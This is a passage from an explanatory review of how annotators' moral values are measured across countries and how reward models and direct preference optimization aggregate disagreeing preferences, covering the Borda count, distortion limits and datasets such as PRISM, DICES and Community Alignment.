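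Japan had the lowest average on five of the six foundations, and Egypt had the highest on five. Japanese people may care less about morality in general, or they may be reluctant to say that anything describes them "extremely well". Which explanation is right affects how countries should be compared. Japan's purity score of 2.63 is close to New Zealand's 2.58 and far below Nigeria's 3.80. But relative to each country's own average across the six foundations, purity is 0.10 points lower in Japan, 0.11 in Nigeria and 0.64 in New Zealand, so on this measure Japan resembles Nigeria.

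The alignment method can detect statements that behave differently from the rest, but it can't settle whether a country's low scores reflect a national habit of answering cautiously. If people in one country give lower answers to every statement about care, the method counts this as less concern for care. Five foundations passed the test, which is good evidence against problems with individual statements but much weaker evidence against cautious answering.

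### How the foundations are linked

Atari and colleagues also drew a network of the foundations for each country, linking two foundations if people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, after controlling for the remaining four. In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another, much like the old division into individualizing and binding foundations. But in 16 of the 19 countries in the main study, all six foundations formed a single cluster. Of the other three, Ireland and New Zealand had the same two clusters as the United States, and in Peru equality and purity formed a separate cluster.

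The foundation with the strongest links to the others was authority in 14 countries, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Care tended to have stronger links in less WEIRD countries. Atari and colleagues conclude that the separation of moral concerns into two groups is characteristic of WEIRD populations, not universal.

This would matter for anyone trying to predict preferences from a few answers. In the United States, how much someone values obedience is a poor guide to how much they value care, but it may be a better guide in Nigeria. But the way people use the scale could produce the same pattern. Agreeing with any of the 36 statements raises the score for its foundation, so someone who readily agrees with everything will score high on all six. If this habit is more common in some countries, the foundations will seem more closely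 linked there, even if people's moral concerns are organized the same way as elsewhere.

### Later tests

Other researchers have mostly confirmed the six factors but have found less support for the two larger groups, individualizing and binding. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, analyzed answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana. They found good support for the six foundations but only weak support for the two groups. They also cite a study in Britain and the United States in which loyalty to one's country and loyalty to one's group were separate factors.

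Wild and colleagues note that Dogruyol and colleagues (2024) also found support for the six factors in Türkiye. When the Turkish researchers divided 1,099 people into two clusters, one scored high and the other low on every foundation. Again, this could mean that some people take morality more seriously than others, or that some agree more readily with whatever a questionnaire states. The total score barely predicted how much people contributed to a common pot in an economic game (a correlation of 0.06).

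Purity scores still fall slightly short on reliability in some countries. Reliability measures how consistently people answer the statements about one foundation. In *The immorality of too much money*, which used the questionnaire in 20 nations, the reliability for purity was 0.68 in both Argentina and Belgium, just below the usual standard of 0.70. Before collecting their results, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published a plan to test a German translation on about 1,200 people, including tests of invariance, in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*.

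*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaires used around the world, found limited evidence that the first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire worked outside Western societies and judged the second to be better. Studies in a single country can confirm that the six factors exist there, but they can't show that a score of 4 in Ghana means the same as a score of 4 in Türkiye. The evidence for comparing countries therefore still comes mainly from the 19-country study.

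### What this means for the theory

The tests support the theory's claim about structure better than its claim about weights. In every country where researchers have tried the second questionnaire, people's answers group roughly into the kinds of concern the theory predicts. This is some evidence for psychic unity, but the researchers wrote the statements to match six foundations and discarded those that fitted badly. Finding six factors among the rest shows that people in many countries can recognize these distinctions, but it doesn't establish that they would draw them unprompted or that the six foundations cover all of morality. Rival lists of moral universals, including the seven cooperative behaviors, divide morality differently.

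Some critics want fewer foundations, either because they think all moral judgment is ultimately about harm or because they think it is about fairness. The low correlation between equality and proportionality counts against treating fairness as a single preference for equal shares, but a defender of the fairness view could reply that people apply one sense of fairness to different circumstances, as Baumard and Sperber argued about economic games. Correlations between questionnaire answers will not resolve this, because the strength of a correlation does not show whether two answers have a common source.

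The claim about weights is also doubtful within one country, because average scores depend on how the statements are worded. Equality has a lower average than care nearly everywhere, but many of the equality statements are extreme, and plenty of people who care about equality will reject the idea that everyone should earn the same. Milder statements would have raised equality's scores without any change in people's values. So foundation scores, like the ethnographic records, don't show how people trade one value off against another. The same caution applies to researchers who use foundation scores to predict how annotators label text.

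Failed invariance is not evidence that people's values differ, either. It means we know less about how similar the groups are. In the example of the two groups, failed invariance made equal concern look unequal, but it could just as easily hide a real difference.

### Does choosing between responses avoid the problem?

Reward models usually learn from choices, not ratings, which removes one source of trouble. Suppose an annotator who rated responses would follow the formula

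rating = a + b × (how good the annotator finds the response)

where a is high for generous raters and b, which is always positive, is large for people who use the whole scale. When the annotator compares two responses, a appears on both sides and cancels out. The value of b can stretch or shrink the gap between the ratings, but it can't reverse their order. A generous annotator who would give two replies 9 and 8 and a strict one who would give them 5 and 2 both choose the first reply. If Japanese respondents avoid the top of the scale, this habit won't affect which of two replies they prefer. Annotators also don't need to judge how loyal or caring they are by the standards of their neighbors.

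The drawback is that choices don't show the overall level of approval. An annotator who likes both replies and one who finds both offensive each record only which reply they prefer.

Differences in meaning do not cancel out, because they can affect one reply and not the other. For example, suppose a user's parents oppose their choice of career. One reply advises the user to respect their parents' wishes, and the other tells them to decide for themselves. Two annotators have the same values, and on a ten-point scale both would give 8 to advice to hear the parents out, 6 to advice to decide alone and 3 to advice to obey. The first annotator takes "respect" to mean hearing the parents out, so they prefer the reply that advises respect, by 8 to 6. The second takes it to mean obeying, so they prefer the other reply, by 6 to 3. In pooled data, their different choices look like a disagreement about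 values.

People with different moral concerns can also make the same choice. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a funeral custom, and two annotators both prefer the reply that politely declines. One is worried about hurting mourners, while the other thinks the custom is sacred. They would probably disagree if the prompt made clear that no mourner would hear the joke. A reward model trained only on the original prompt could not learn which reason mattered, and might generalize in a way that one of the two would reject.

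Groups can understand words differently in the prompt and in either response, and translation adds more differences. The Iranian researchers would still have had trouble with "unnatural" if they had asked people to choose between two statements containing the word. The questionnaire studies did not test choices between responses, so they don't show how often differences in meaning change an annotator's decision. A developer could find out by rewording the responses. If two groups disagree about the advice to respect one's parents, the developer can replace "respect" with "listen to" in one version and "obey" in another. If the groups agree on both versions, they had understood the original reply differently, and if they still disagree, a difference in values becomes more likely.

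## What a reward model computes when annotators disagree

Two annotators can understand both replies in the same way and still prefer different ones. A developer who pools their choices turns them into a score that doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed. If 70% of choices favor a warm reply over a brisk one, 30% of annotators may prefer the brisk reply, or all of them may slightly prefer the warm one and choose inconsistently. In the second case, a system that always gives the warm reply will suit everybody. In the first, it will give three users in ten the wrong reply every time. Hiring more annotators wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because their choices would also split 70–30. The developer would have to ask the same people again and keep track of who made each choice, which pooled data don't show.

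Siththaranjan and colleagues treat noise and disagreement as one problem. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the response and z is the hidden context. Differences in z produce lasting disagreement when z is the annotator's identity, and noise when z is a lapse of attention. z can also be the annotator's instructions, since some datasets ask for the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The reward model's score r(a) leaves out z, so training has to combine the utilities of people with different z into one number for each response.

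### Why the scores follow the Borda count

If there are only two responses, the one that most people choose gets the higher score. If there are more, the model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the fraction of comparisons it wins, on average, against the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for an idealized reward model, which has unlimited comparisons of every pair and can give each response any score. The proof is short. Training raises a response's score as long as the model predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the score if the model predicts too many. At the best fit, the predictions are right on average for every response y:

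average of 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))) = average of P(y preferred to y′)

Both averages run over all candidates y′. (The comparison of y with itself counts as a tie, which doesn't affect the order.) The right side is the Borda count of y, and the left side rises with r(y). So a response with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929 in a paper on calculating tournament results. The equation also applies to direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this technique raises the probability of responses, relative to the original model, in the order of their Borda counts, so it follows the same voting rule.

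This matters when annotators have different utility functions, but not when they share one and their choices differ only through Bradley–Terry noise, because the Borda order is then the order they all agree on.

### A winner that nobody ranks first

Suppose half of the annotators rank four responses in the order A, C, D, B, and the other half in the order B, C, D, A. Everyone chooses consistently.

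| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Wins against D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | – | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| C | 50% | 50% | – | 100% | 0.67 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 0% | – | 0.33 |

The pooled ranking is an averaged artifact, because no contributor holds it. It puts C first, although nobody ranks C first, and A and B tied for second, although everybody ranks one of them first and the other last. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for C, 0 for A and B, and −0.53 for D. If the original model gave all four responses equally often and training then pushed it toward high scores with β = 5, it would give C about 87% of the time.

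The scores also imply that C beats A in 63% of comparisons, but annotators split evenly between the two. C leads only because the candidates include D, which everyone ranks below C. If we remove D, the other three tie. If we replace D with a response that everyone ranks just below A, then A wins with a Borda count of 0.67. So whoever picks the candidate responses can decide the winner without changing anyone's opinion of A, B or C.

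The ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups disagree about which of two responses is better. Raising a third response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two. Collecting more data would not fix this, because the Borda count itself depends on what each response is compared with.

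Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effects in Pew Research Center surveys, treating the possible answers to each question as candidate responses. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count put the third answer first, although Republicans, Democrats and people with no party leaning each ranked it only second or third. They selected this question as an illustration, but they also checked 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. Varying how often each answer appeared could change the Borda ranking for 306 of them (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking.

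Duplicates are a likely source of uneven sampling, because language models tend to write the same answer many times in different words. In the example with four responses, adding a paraphrase of D would raise C's Borda count from 0.67 to 0.75, since C would then beat two opponents every time instead of one. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved that standard reward fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates, and illustrated this with answers to the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and also played three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance had the highest average score in the original data, but descriptions of art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies of some answers. Procaccia and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show how common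 such duplicates are in real datasets, or how often they cause problems.

### How much people care

The Borda count also ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the chatbot that advises students on college admissions, suppose that 80% of students lose 1 unit of utility when they read about the Pell Grant and 20% gain 10. The average change is

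0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

so the students are better off on average if the chatbot mentions the grant. But if everyone votes for what they prefer, 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it, and the reward model scores that reply ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 points lower. The gap would still be 1.39 if the low-income students gained 1,000 units.

It is tempting to conclude that the reward model simply follows the majority, but another of their examples rules that out.

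| Response | Utility for 60% of people | Utility for another 30% | Utility for the last 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

Response a has the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to either alternative. But the reward model ranks b first, because 90% of people prefer b to c, while only 60% prefer a to c.

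Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by showing that a response's Borda count is its average percentile. Each person in effect ranks the response among all the candidates, and they can't rank it higher than first, however strongly they prefer it. The researchers point out that this limit can be good or bad. It hurt the students who needed the grant, but without it a system could cater to whoever had the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous.

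They also proved that the reward model ranks responses by average utility if individual differences from that average behave like independent random draws from the same distribution for every response. Each difference is a person's utility for a response minus the average utility of that response. Careless mistakes may well meet this condition, but differences in values usually won't, because someone who dislikes one blunt reply will probably dislike the next one too, and because people disagree about some responses much more than about others. In the Pell Grant example, people disagree about only one reply.

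### Why a better algorithm cannot recover the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues used two imaginary populations to show that no method can reliably estimate average utility from the same data. In the first, half the people value response b 3 points more than a, and the other half value it 1 point less, so b is better by 1 point on average. In the second, half value b 1 point more and half value it 3 points less, so a is better by 1 point on average. Both populations split evenly when they choose between a and b. Any method that uses only these choices must give the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about at least one.

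The people in this proof always choose the response they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries some information, since a person who picks one response 60% of the time presumably cares less than one who picks it 99% of the time. But pooling hides this information too. Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average utilities of even two annotators from unlimited pooled data when both choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

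Shirali and colleagues explain why no method can recover a population's average utilities from anonymous choices alone. If we multiply everyone's utilities by 100 and add indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total, the average utility of each response stays the same, but 99% of the choices become coin flips. As the multiplier and the number of indifferent people grow together, the data from every population approach an even split, whatever the averages are. Developers who want the average therefore need additional information. Linking even two choices by the same person can help.

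### How bad the result can be

An imperfect estimate can still lead to a good system. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average utility a developer can lose by relying on pooled comparisons in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They scale each person's utilities to between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, where a factor k sets how reliably they pick the response they like more. If k is 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

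A method's distortion is the average utility of the best possible system divided by the average utility of the system that the method produces, in the worst case. If each annotator makes only one comparison and there are many candidate responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

The minimum distortion is about 1.1 for k = 1, 2.5 for k = 5 and 5 for k = 10. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda count's worst-case distortion is higher than this minimum but no higher than its square. For k = 5, it is therefore between 2.5 and 6.4.

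The loss comes from people who care intensely about something that few others want. With k = 5, suppose that 9% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 91% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.04. Comparisons between any two answers then split almost evenly. The first answer has an average utility of 0.09, about two and a half times that of any other, but nothing in the data identifies it.

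The formula implies, oddly, that very careful annotators are worse than erratic ones for estimating total utility, provided that there are enough erratic ones. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) spells this out. As k rises, annotators choose the response they prefer more reliably, but their choices reveal less about how much they prefer it. When k is close to zero, the chance of choosing a response rises almost in proportion to its advantage in utility, so the votes nearly add up to total utility.

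These limits assume that training can move the system all the way to the top-scoring response. Developers usually keep the trained system close to the original model, which can make the outcome much worse. Suppose that most comparisons involve a popular response c, which the original model almost never produces. The system then has to choose between a and b, but their scores depend mostly on how each does against c. If a small minority loves b, then b may beat c more often than a does and get the higher score, even though most people prefer a to b. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with k in such cases. They note that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by visitors' choices between two anonymous answers, uses the same formula. Its ranking may therefore depend on which models it pairs most often, and it deliberately shows new and highly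 ranked models more.

Worst cases are often contrived, and there is some evidence that ordinary losses are smaller. Brodkey and colleagues simulated comparisons from people's ratings of four coffees and applied Nash learning from human feedback, a method that works directly with win rates and has the best possible worst-case guarantee. The best fixed choice of coffees for the worst-served group would have given its members about 28% more utility than the method did. Coffee is an easy case, though, because nobody finds any of the options offensive or dangerous.

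### The case for Borda

So far, average utility has been the standard, but a developer may not want to maximize it. Suppose a system can send the panicking user a warm reply, a brisk one or a mixture. From best to worst, 60% of annotators rank these warm, mixed, brisk, and the other 40% rank them mixed, brisk, warm. A majority ranks the warm reply first, but its Borda count is only 0.60, compared with 0.70 for the mixed reply. Nobody ranks the mixed reply last, while 40% rank the warm one last. Many committees would also choose the mixed reply.

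The Borda count is usually defended for favoring what Halpern and colleagues call "breadth of acceptability" and ranking polarizing responses lower. The standard criticism is that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one third of users strongly want a long summary, one third strongly want a short one, and the rest slightly prefer a medium length. The medium summary gets the highest Borda count even though its average utility is 1 and that of each of the others is 1.33, a result they call "mediocrity promotion". But the medium summary gives everyone a utility of 1, while either of the others gives two thirds of users nothing, so someone who cares about fairness might well choose it. It also wins narrowly, beating each of the others in only 50.3% of comparisons.

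Halpern and colleagues go too far when they describe the Borda winner as a response that no subgroup strongly objects to. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find deeply offensive. With only two candidates, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the offensive response wins. The Borda count can find a compromise only if the candidates include one, which in practice depends on what the language model happened to write.

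The Borda count also has the practical advantage that developers can calculate it from the percentages in pairwise comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this is true of essentially no other voting rule that awards points for each place in a person's ranking (for example, one point for first place and none for the rest). The others require each person's whole ranking. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that developers can get other kinds of rules by changing the penalty in training. Some developers already use another rule, perhaps without meaning to. Halpern and colleagues point out that if developers replace each set of votes with the majority's choice before training, the model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

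No rule that produces a single ranking can follow the majority in every case, because majorities can contradict one another. Suppose that a third of annotators rank three replies, from best to worst, as warm > mixed > brisk, a third as mixed > brisk > warm, and a third as brisk > warm > mixed. Two thirds prefer warm to mixed, two thirds prefer mixed to brisk, and two thirds prefer brisk to warm, so any ranking must go against at least one of these majorities. All three replies have a Borda count of 0.50, and the reward model gives them equal scores. Equal scores imply that annotators split evenly on every pair, but they actually split two to one. A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that people don't care which reply they get.

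Annotators may also have a reason to lie. In the earlier example, the 60% who like the warm reply best could make it win by claiming to prefer the brisk reply to the mixed one. If just over a third of them did so, the mixed reply's Borda count would fall below 0.60, and the warm reply would come out ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this weakness is well known in voting theory and applies to reward models too. Few paid annotators are likely to bother, since they have little stake in the outcome and don't know how others will vote. An organized group rating a public chatbot's answers would have more to gain.

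### Where real reward models depart from the theorem

The theorem assumes that the developer knows how people would choose between every pair of candidates. In real datasets, most pairs never appear, and annotators often judge responses that a language model has just written and that no one will compare again. There is also no fixed list of candidates, as there would be in an election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that possible outputs form a vast, continuous space, and that the model producing them changes while developers collect the data.

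The theorem also assumes that each response can have any score, but a real reward model has to score responses it has never seen, so it relies on features that many responses share. This can make it violate even unanimity, the principle that a response everyone prefers should score higher. Suppose a model scores replies by a weighted sum of warmth and detail. For three quarters of annotators, a reply's utility rises by 1 for each point of warmth and by 5 for each point of detail. For the other quarter, it falls by 5 for each point of warmth and by 1 for each point of detail. Some training pairs differ by one point of warmth, and others by five points of detail. In each pair, three quarters of annotators choose the warmer or more detailed reply.

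The best fit gives warmth a weight of ln(3) = 1.10 per point and detail a weight of 1.10 / 5 = 0.22. Suppose a new reply, X, is one point less warm and one point more detailed than another new reply, Y. X is better by −1 + 5 = 4 for the majority and by 5 − 1 = 4 for the minority. Everyone prefers X, but the model scores it lower by 1.10 − 0.22 = 0.88. The model inferred the weights from how often people chose warmth or detail, and the votes did not record how much each mattered to them.

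More comparisons of X and Y would correct this particular mistake, but the problem is more general. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that the Bradley–Terry penalty and a broad family of similar ones can violate unanimity whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues add that this can happen even if the developer knows every annotator's choice on every pair. They also report that Hollender and Kraiczy have since extended the result to more flexible models. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy also found a way to reweight the penalty that restores unanimity. The proofs show that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur.

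In simple tests, trained models still come fairly close to what the theorem predicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated people who agreed about most options and were sharply divided about the rest. The model's learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from average utility where people were divided. Shirali and colleagues trained the language model Llama-3-8B on choices by three simulated types of users, who wanted long, short or medium-length text. The reward model agreed with the users' average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. Direct preference optimization agreed on only 67.4%, even though in theory it follows the same voting rule, so imperfect training can matter more than the rule.

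## What annotators choose and what trained reward models favour

Measuring how much annotators disagree requires records of which real person chose which response, and several recent datasets contain them. Simulations can't measure this, because researchers decide in advance how much simulated annotators will differ. Researchers have also tested trained reward models to see which answers they score highly.

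### Choices in five countries

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people which replies they would prefer from a chatbot, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", with four short replies to choose from. One was the default answer of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The same model wrote the other three to express particular values, and the researchers selected one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. In the paper's example, a user struggling with a loss could be told about the support of faith or that healing takes time.

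For 70% of the requests, the replies differed on one of Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions (traditional against secular-rational values, and survival against self-expression). Zhang and colleagues concentrated on these dimensions because they had divided people most in a pilot study. The researchers were looking for disagreement, so we can't infer from their survey how often people disagree about chatbot replies in general.

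The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular-rational one, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for survival and self-expression. In all five countries the averages formed a single hump centered near "balanced", with many people far from the center in every direction. The distributions were similar across countries, even though Inglehart and Welzel derived their dimensions from differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because their own questions were about topics like travel and writing, while the World Values Survey has questions about God and abortion.

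It is tempting to conclude that most people are moderates and that a large minority are not. But people who chose at random would produce a similar hump. Someone who picks blindly among the three scored replies will average 0.5, and the standard deviation of such scores is

√(1/6) / √(number of scored choices)

Each participant saw about seven requests per dimension. If every choice had been scored, the standard deviation from chance alone would be 0.15. But the main analysis left out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans chose 61% of the time and Indians 35%. This leaves about three scored choices per dimension for a typical American and between four and five for a typical Indian, so the standard deviation from chance alone would be about 0.25 in the United States and 0.19 in India.

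If people chose at random three times per dimension, 55% of them would end up off-center on both dimensions, spread evenly over the four corners of the chart. Finding people in every corner is therefore weak evidence that they hold different values. A position in the middle is equally hard to interpret, because people there may like balanced replies or may pick a traditional reply to one request and a secular reply to the next.

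The choices that the researchers left out are easier to interpret. A blind chooser would pick the default answer 25% of the time, but participants picked it far more often:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default answer |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

This is the survey's best evidence of agreement, at least in the United States, though it is less clear what people agreed on. They may have liked the default answer's values, or just found that answer more natural than replies a model had written to represent a position. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these choices, since the default answer usually leaned toward self-expression and gave that side an extra option. When they included them, the scores shifted toward self-expression, although a sizable group in each country still leaned toward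 survival values.

### Answers that nobody was offered

Zhang and colleagues also gave the 60 requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which values the answers expressed. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time. GPT-4o judged almost all the English answers to be secular-rational and to favor self-expression. The pattern was similar but less consistent in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

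The study's headline figure is that the English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. To calculate it, the researchers took the lowest score of any model on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This figure is close to what chance would produce. If the lowest model scores had been exactly at the balanced point, about 40% of people making three random choices per dimension would have counted as a match. So the 41% is poor evidence that the other 59% want something the models don't provide.

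The researchers' evidence on candidate responses is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how consistently people choose. Developers usually collect several answers to the same prompt, from one model or several, and show annotators up to four of them. Averaged over the 21 models, a set of four collected this way contained at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. When the researchers instead asked each model to produce all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%, though the instruction didn't mention either dimension. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one response makes similar ones less likely in the same set.

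To test how a narrow set of candidate responses affects training, the researchers simulated an annotator who always chose by the same value. A judge model compared candidate responses to prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset, and picked the most traditional one each time. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first to imitate the chosen responses and then on the choices themselves, using direct preference optimization. They then checked how often its new answers were more traditional than its old ones, which would be 50% of the time if training had no effect. They repeated this for the other three values.

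| Value the judge always chose | Candidates from one model | Candidates from 21 models | Candidates from one model asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

The traditional judge's preference stayed the same throughout, but its choices among the first set of candidates taught the model nothing about tradition. Real annotators, too, can only choose among the candidates they are shown. Suppose that half of them would like a grieving user to hear about faith, but all four candidates are secular. They will choose on some other ground, such as warmth or length, and may well agree with the other half. The data would then look unanimous because no candidate mentioned faith.

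Neither method measures disagreement neutrally, because asking for diverse values can distort the data in the other direction. In the survey, most Americans chose the default reply over those written to express a position. A dataset full of replies that express a position might make people seem more divided than they are in ordinary use.

### Who supplies the comparisons

Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of choices by paid annotators in the same five countries. They compare it with PRISM and with the dataset of helpful and harmless responses that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022.

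| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Records who made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| People judging the same prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

The first column overstates how many people influenced the data, because 28 annotators made most of Anthropic's comparisons. They must have averaged more than 3,000 each. A reward model trained on such data could reproduce the habits of a few dozen people very accurately, and neither the scores nor the number of comparisons would reveal this.

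Even careful recruitment can fail to produce a cross-section of the public. The Community Alignment team asked a recruitment company for annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI. In the first round, older people struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call. All annotators needed some English to read the instructions, which probably kept out people with less schooling. A second round and balanced subsets improved the mix of ages, sexes and ethnic groups, but not of education levels. In the full dataset, 69% of the Indian annotators are men, and 27% of the Italian annotators call themselves left-leaning, compared with 9% who call themselves right-leaning.

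Votes from volunteers are distorted in other ways. The French government runs a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Nearly a third of the prompts concern science, technology or education, perhaps because schools and universities use the site heavily. Termignon and colleagues rank the models with the Bradley–Terry formula and warn that the ranking depends on who votes and what they ask. Visitors don't need an account, so researchers can't use the votes to separate stable disagreement from noise.

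### Countries, groups and individuals

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was among the first preference datasets to link each rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants were English speakers born in 75 countries. They first said what they wanted from a chatbot. Each then held about six conversations, a third of them on controversial subjects, and rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

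Participants agreed more about whether a chatbot should be accurate, fluent and helpful than about whether it should reflect their own values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. When asked whether a chatbot should reflect their values, they gave an average rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

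Their ratings of the models varied with place and subject. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and badly in open conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. But some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 participants gave unstable rankings, and only about 900 people represented the world outside Britain and the United States.

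Individual differences were large within one country too. Kirk and colleagues looked for the model that Americans would choose most often if they saw it beside three others picked at random. Its chance of being chosen was 45%, compared with 25% if people chose at random, so people would still choose one of the other three more often than not. Polling only certain people to pick the model tended to hurt those left out. When only white Americans had a say, the chosen model suited Americans as a whole slightly better than one chosen by a representative sample of the same size, but it suited nonwhite Americans less well.

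PRISM can't show how different people judge the same answers, because participants wrote their own prompts. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, allows this comparison. For its more balanced part, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. They kept the ratings of 104 people after removing those who had rushed or given every conversation the same label.

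Most safety datasets use three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to reliably detect a minority view. If 30% of people consider a conversation unsafe, three randomly chosen raters will all call it safe 34% of the time. With 104 raters, the estimated share will usually be within nine percentage points of the true one.

Aroyo and colleagues had similar numbers of raters from several ethnic groups, so they could measure how much the members of each group agreed with one another. On a standard measure of reliability, Latino raters agreed significantly more than the other groups. On two other measures, including the share of raters who gave the most popular answer, white raters agreed most and multiracial raters least. A developer who wanted to replace individual ratings with a few ethnic averages would need to know how well each average represented its group, and in this data the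 answer depends on the statistic used.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 21 countries and recorded participants' values as well as their demographics. Its 4,309 participants rated how offensive social media comments were on a five-point scale, then filled out the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Each of the 4,554 comments received at least 24 labels, three from each of eight world regions. The researchers picked half of the comments because earlier annotators had tended to disagree about them, so these ratings also overstate how often people disagree in general.

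Davani and colleagues found substantial differences between regions, with labels from China, Brazil and Egypt differing significantly from the rest. They argue that individuals' moral values shape these differences. When they sorted the annotators into six groups with similar moral scores, the regions were unevenly represented across the groups. But one group consisted of the people who agreed most with statements about all six moral foundations. As with the questionnaire itself, this could reflect strong moral concern or a habit of agreeing.

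Another result suggests that such habits matter in annotation. Annotators could say that they did not understand a comment. All the comments were in English, yet people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe used this option for 6% of comments, while people in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China used it for only 2%. The second group is unlikely to have understood English slang better. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, in which case some of the regional differences in what counts as offensive come from guessing.

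### The same people two years later

If people differ as much as PRISM suggests, a model trained on one person's choices should please that person far more than a model trained on everyone's. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by bringing back 530 of the original participants. The researchers had trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on all the PRISM choices pooled, and another that also learned a separate profile for each participant. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: these two, the original Llama, and a model given a description of that participant.

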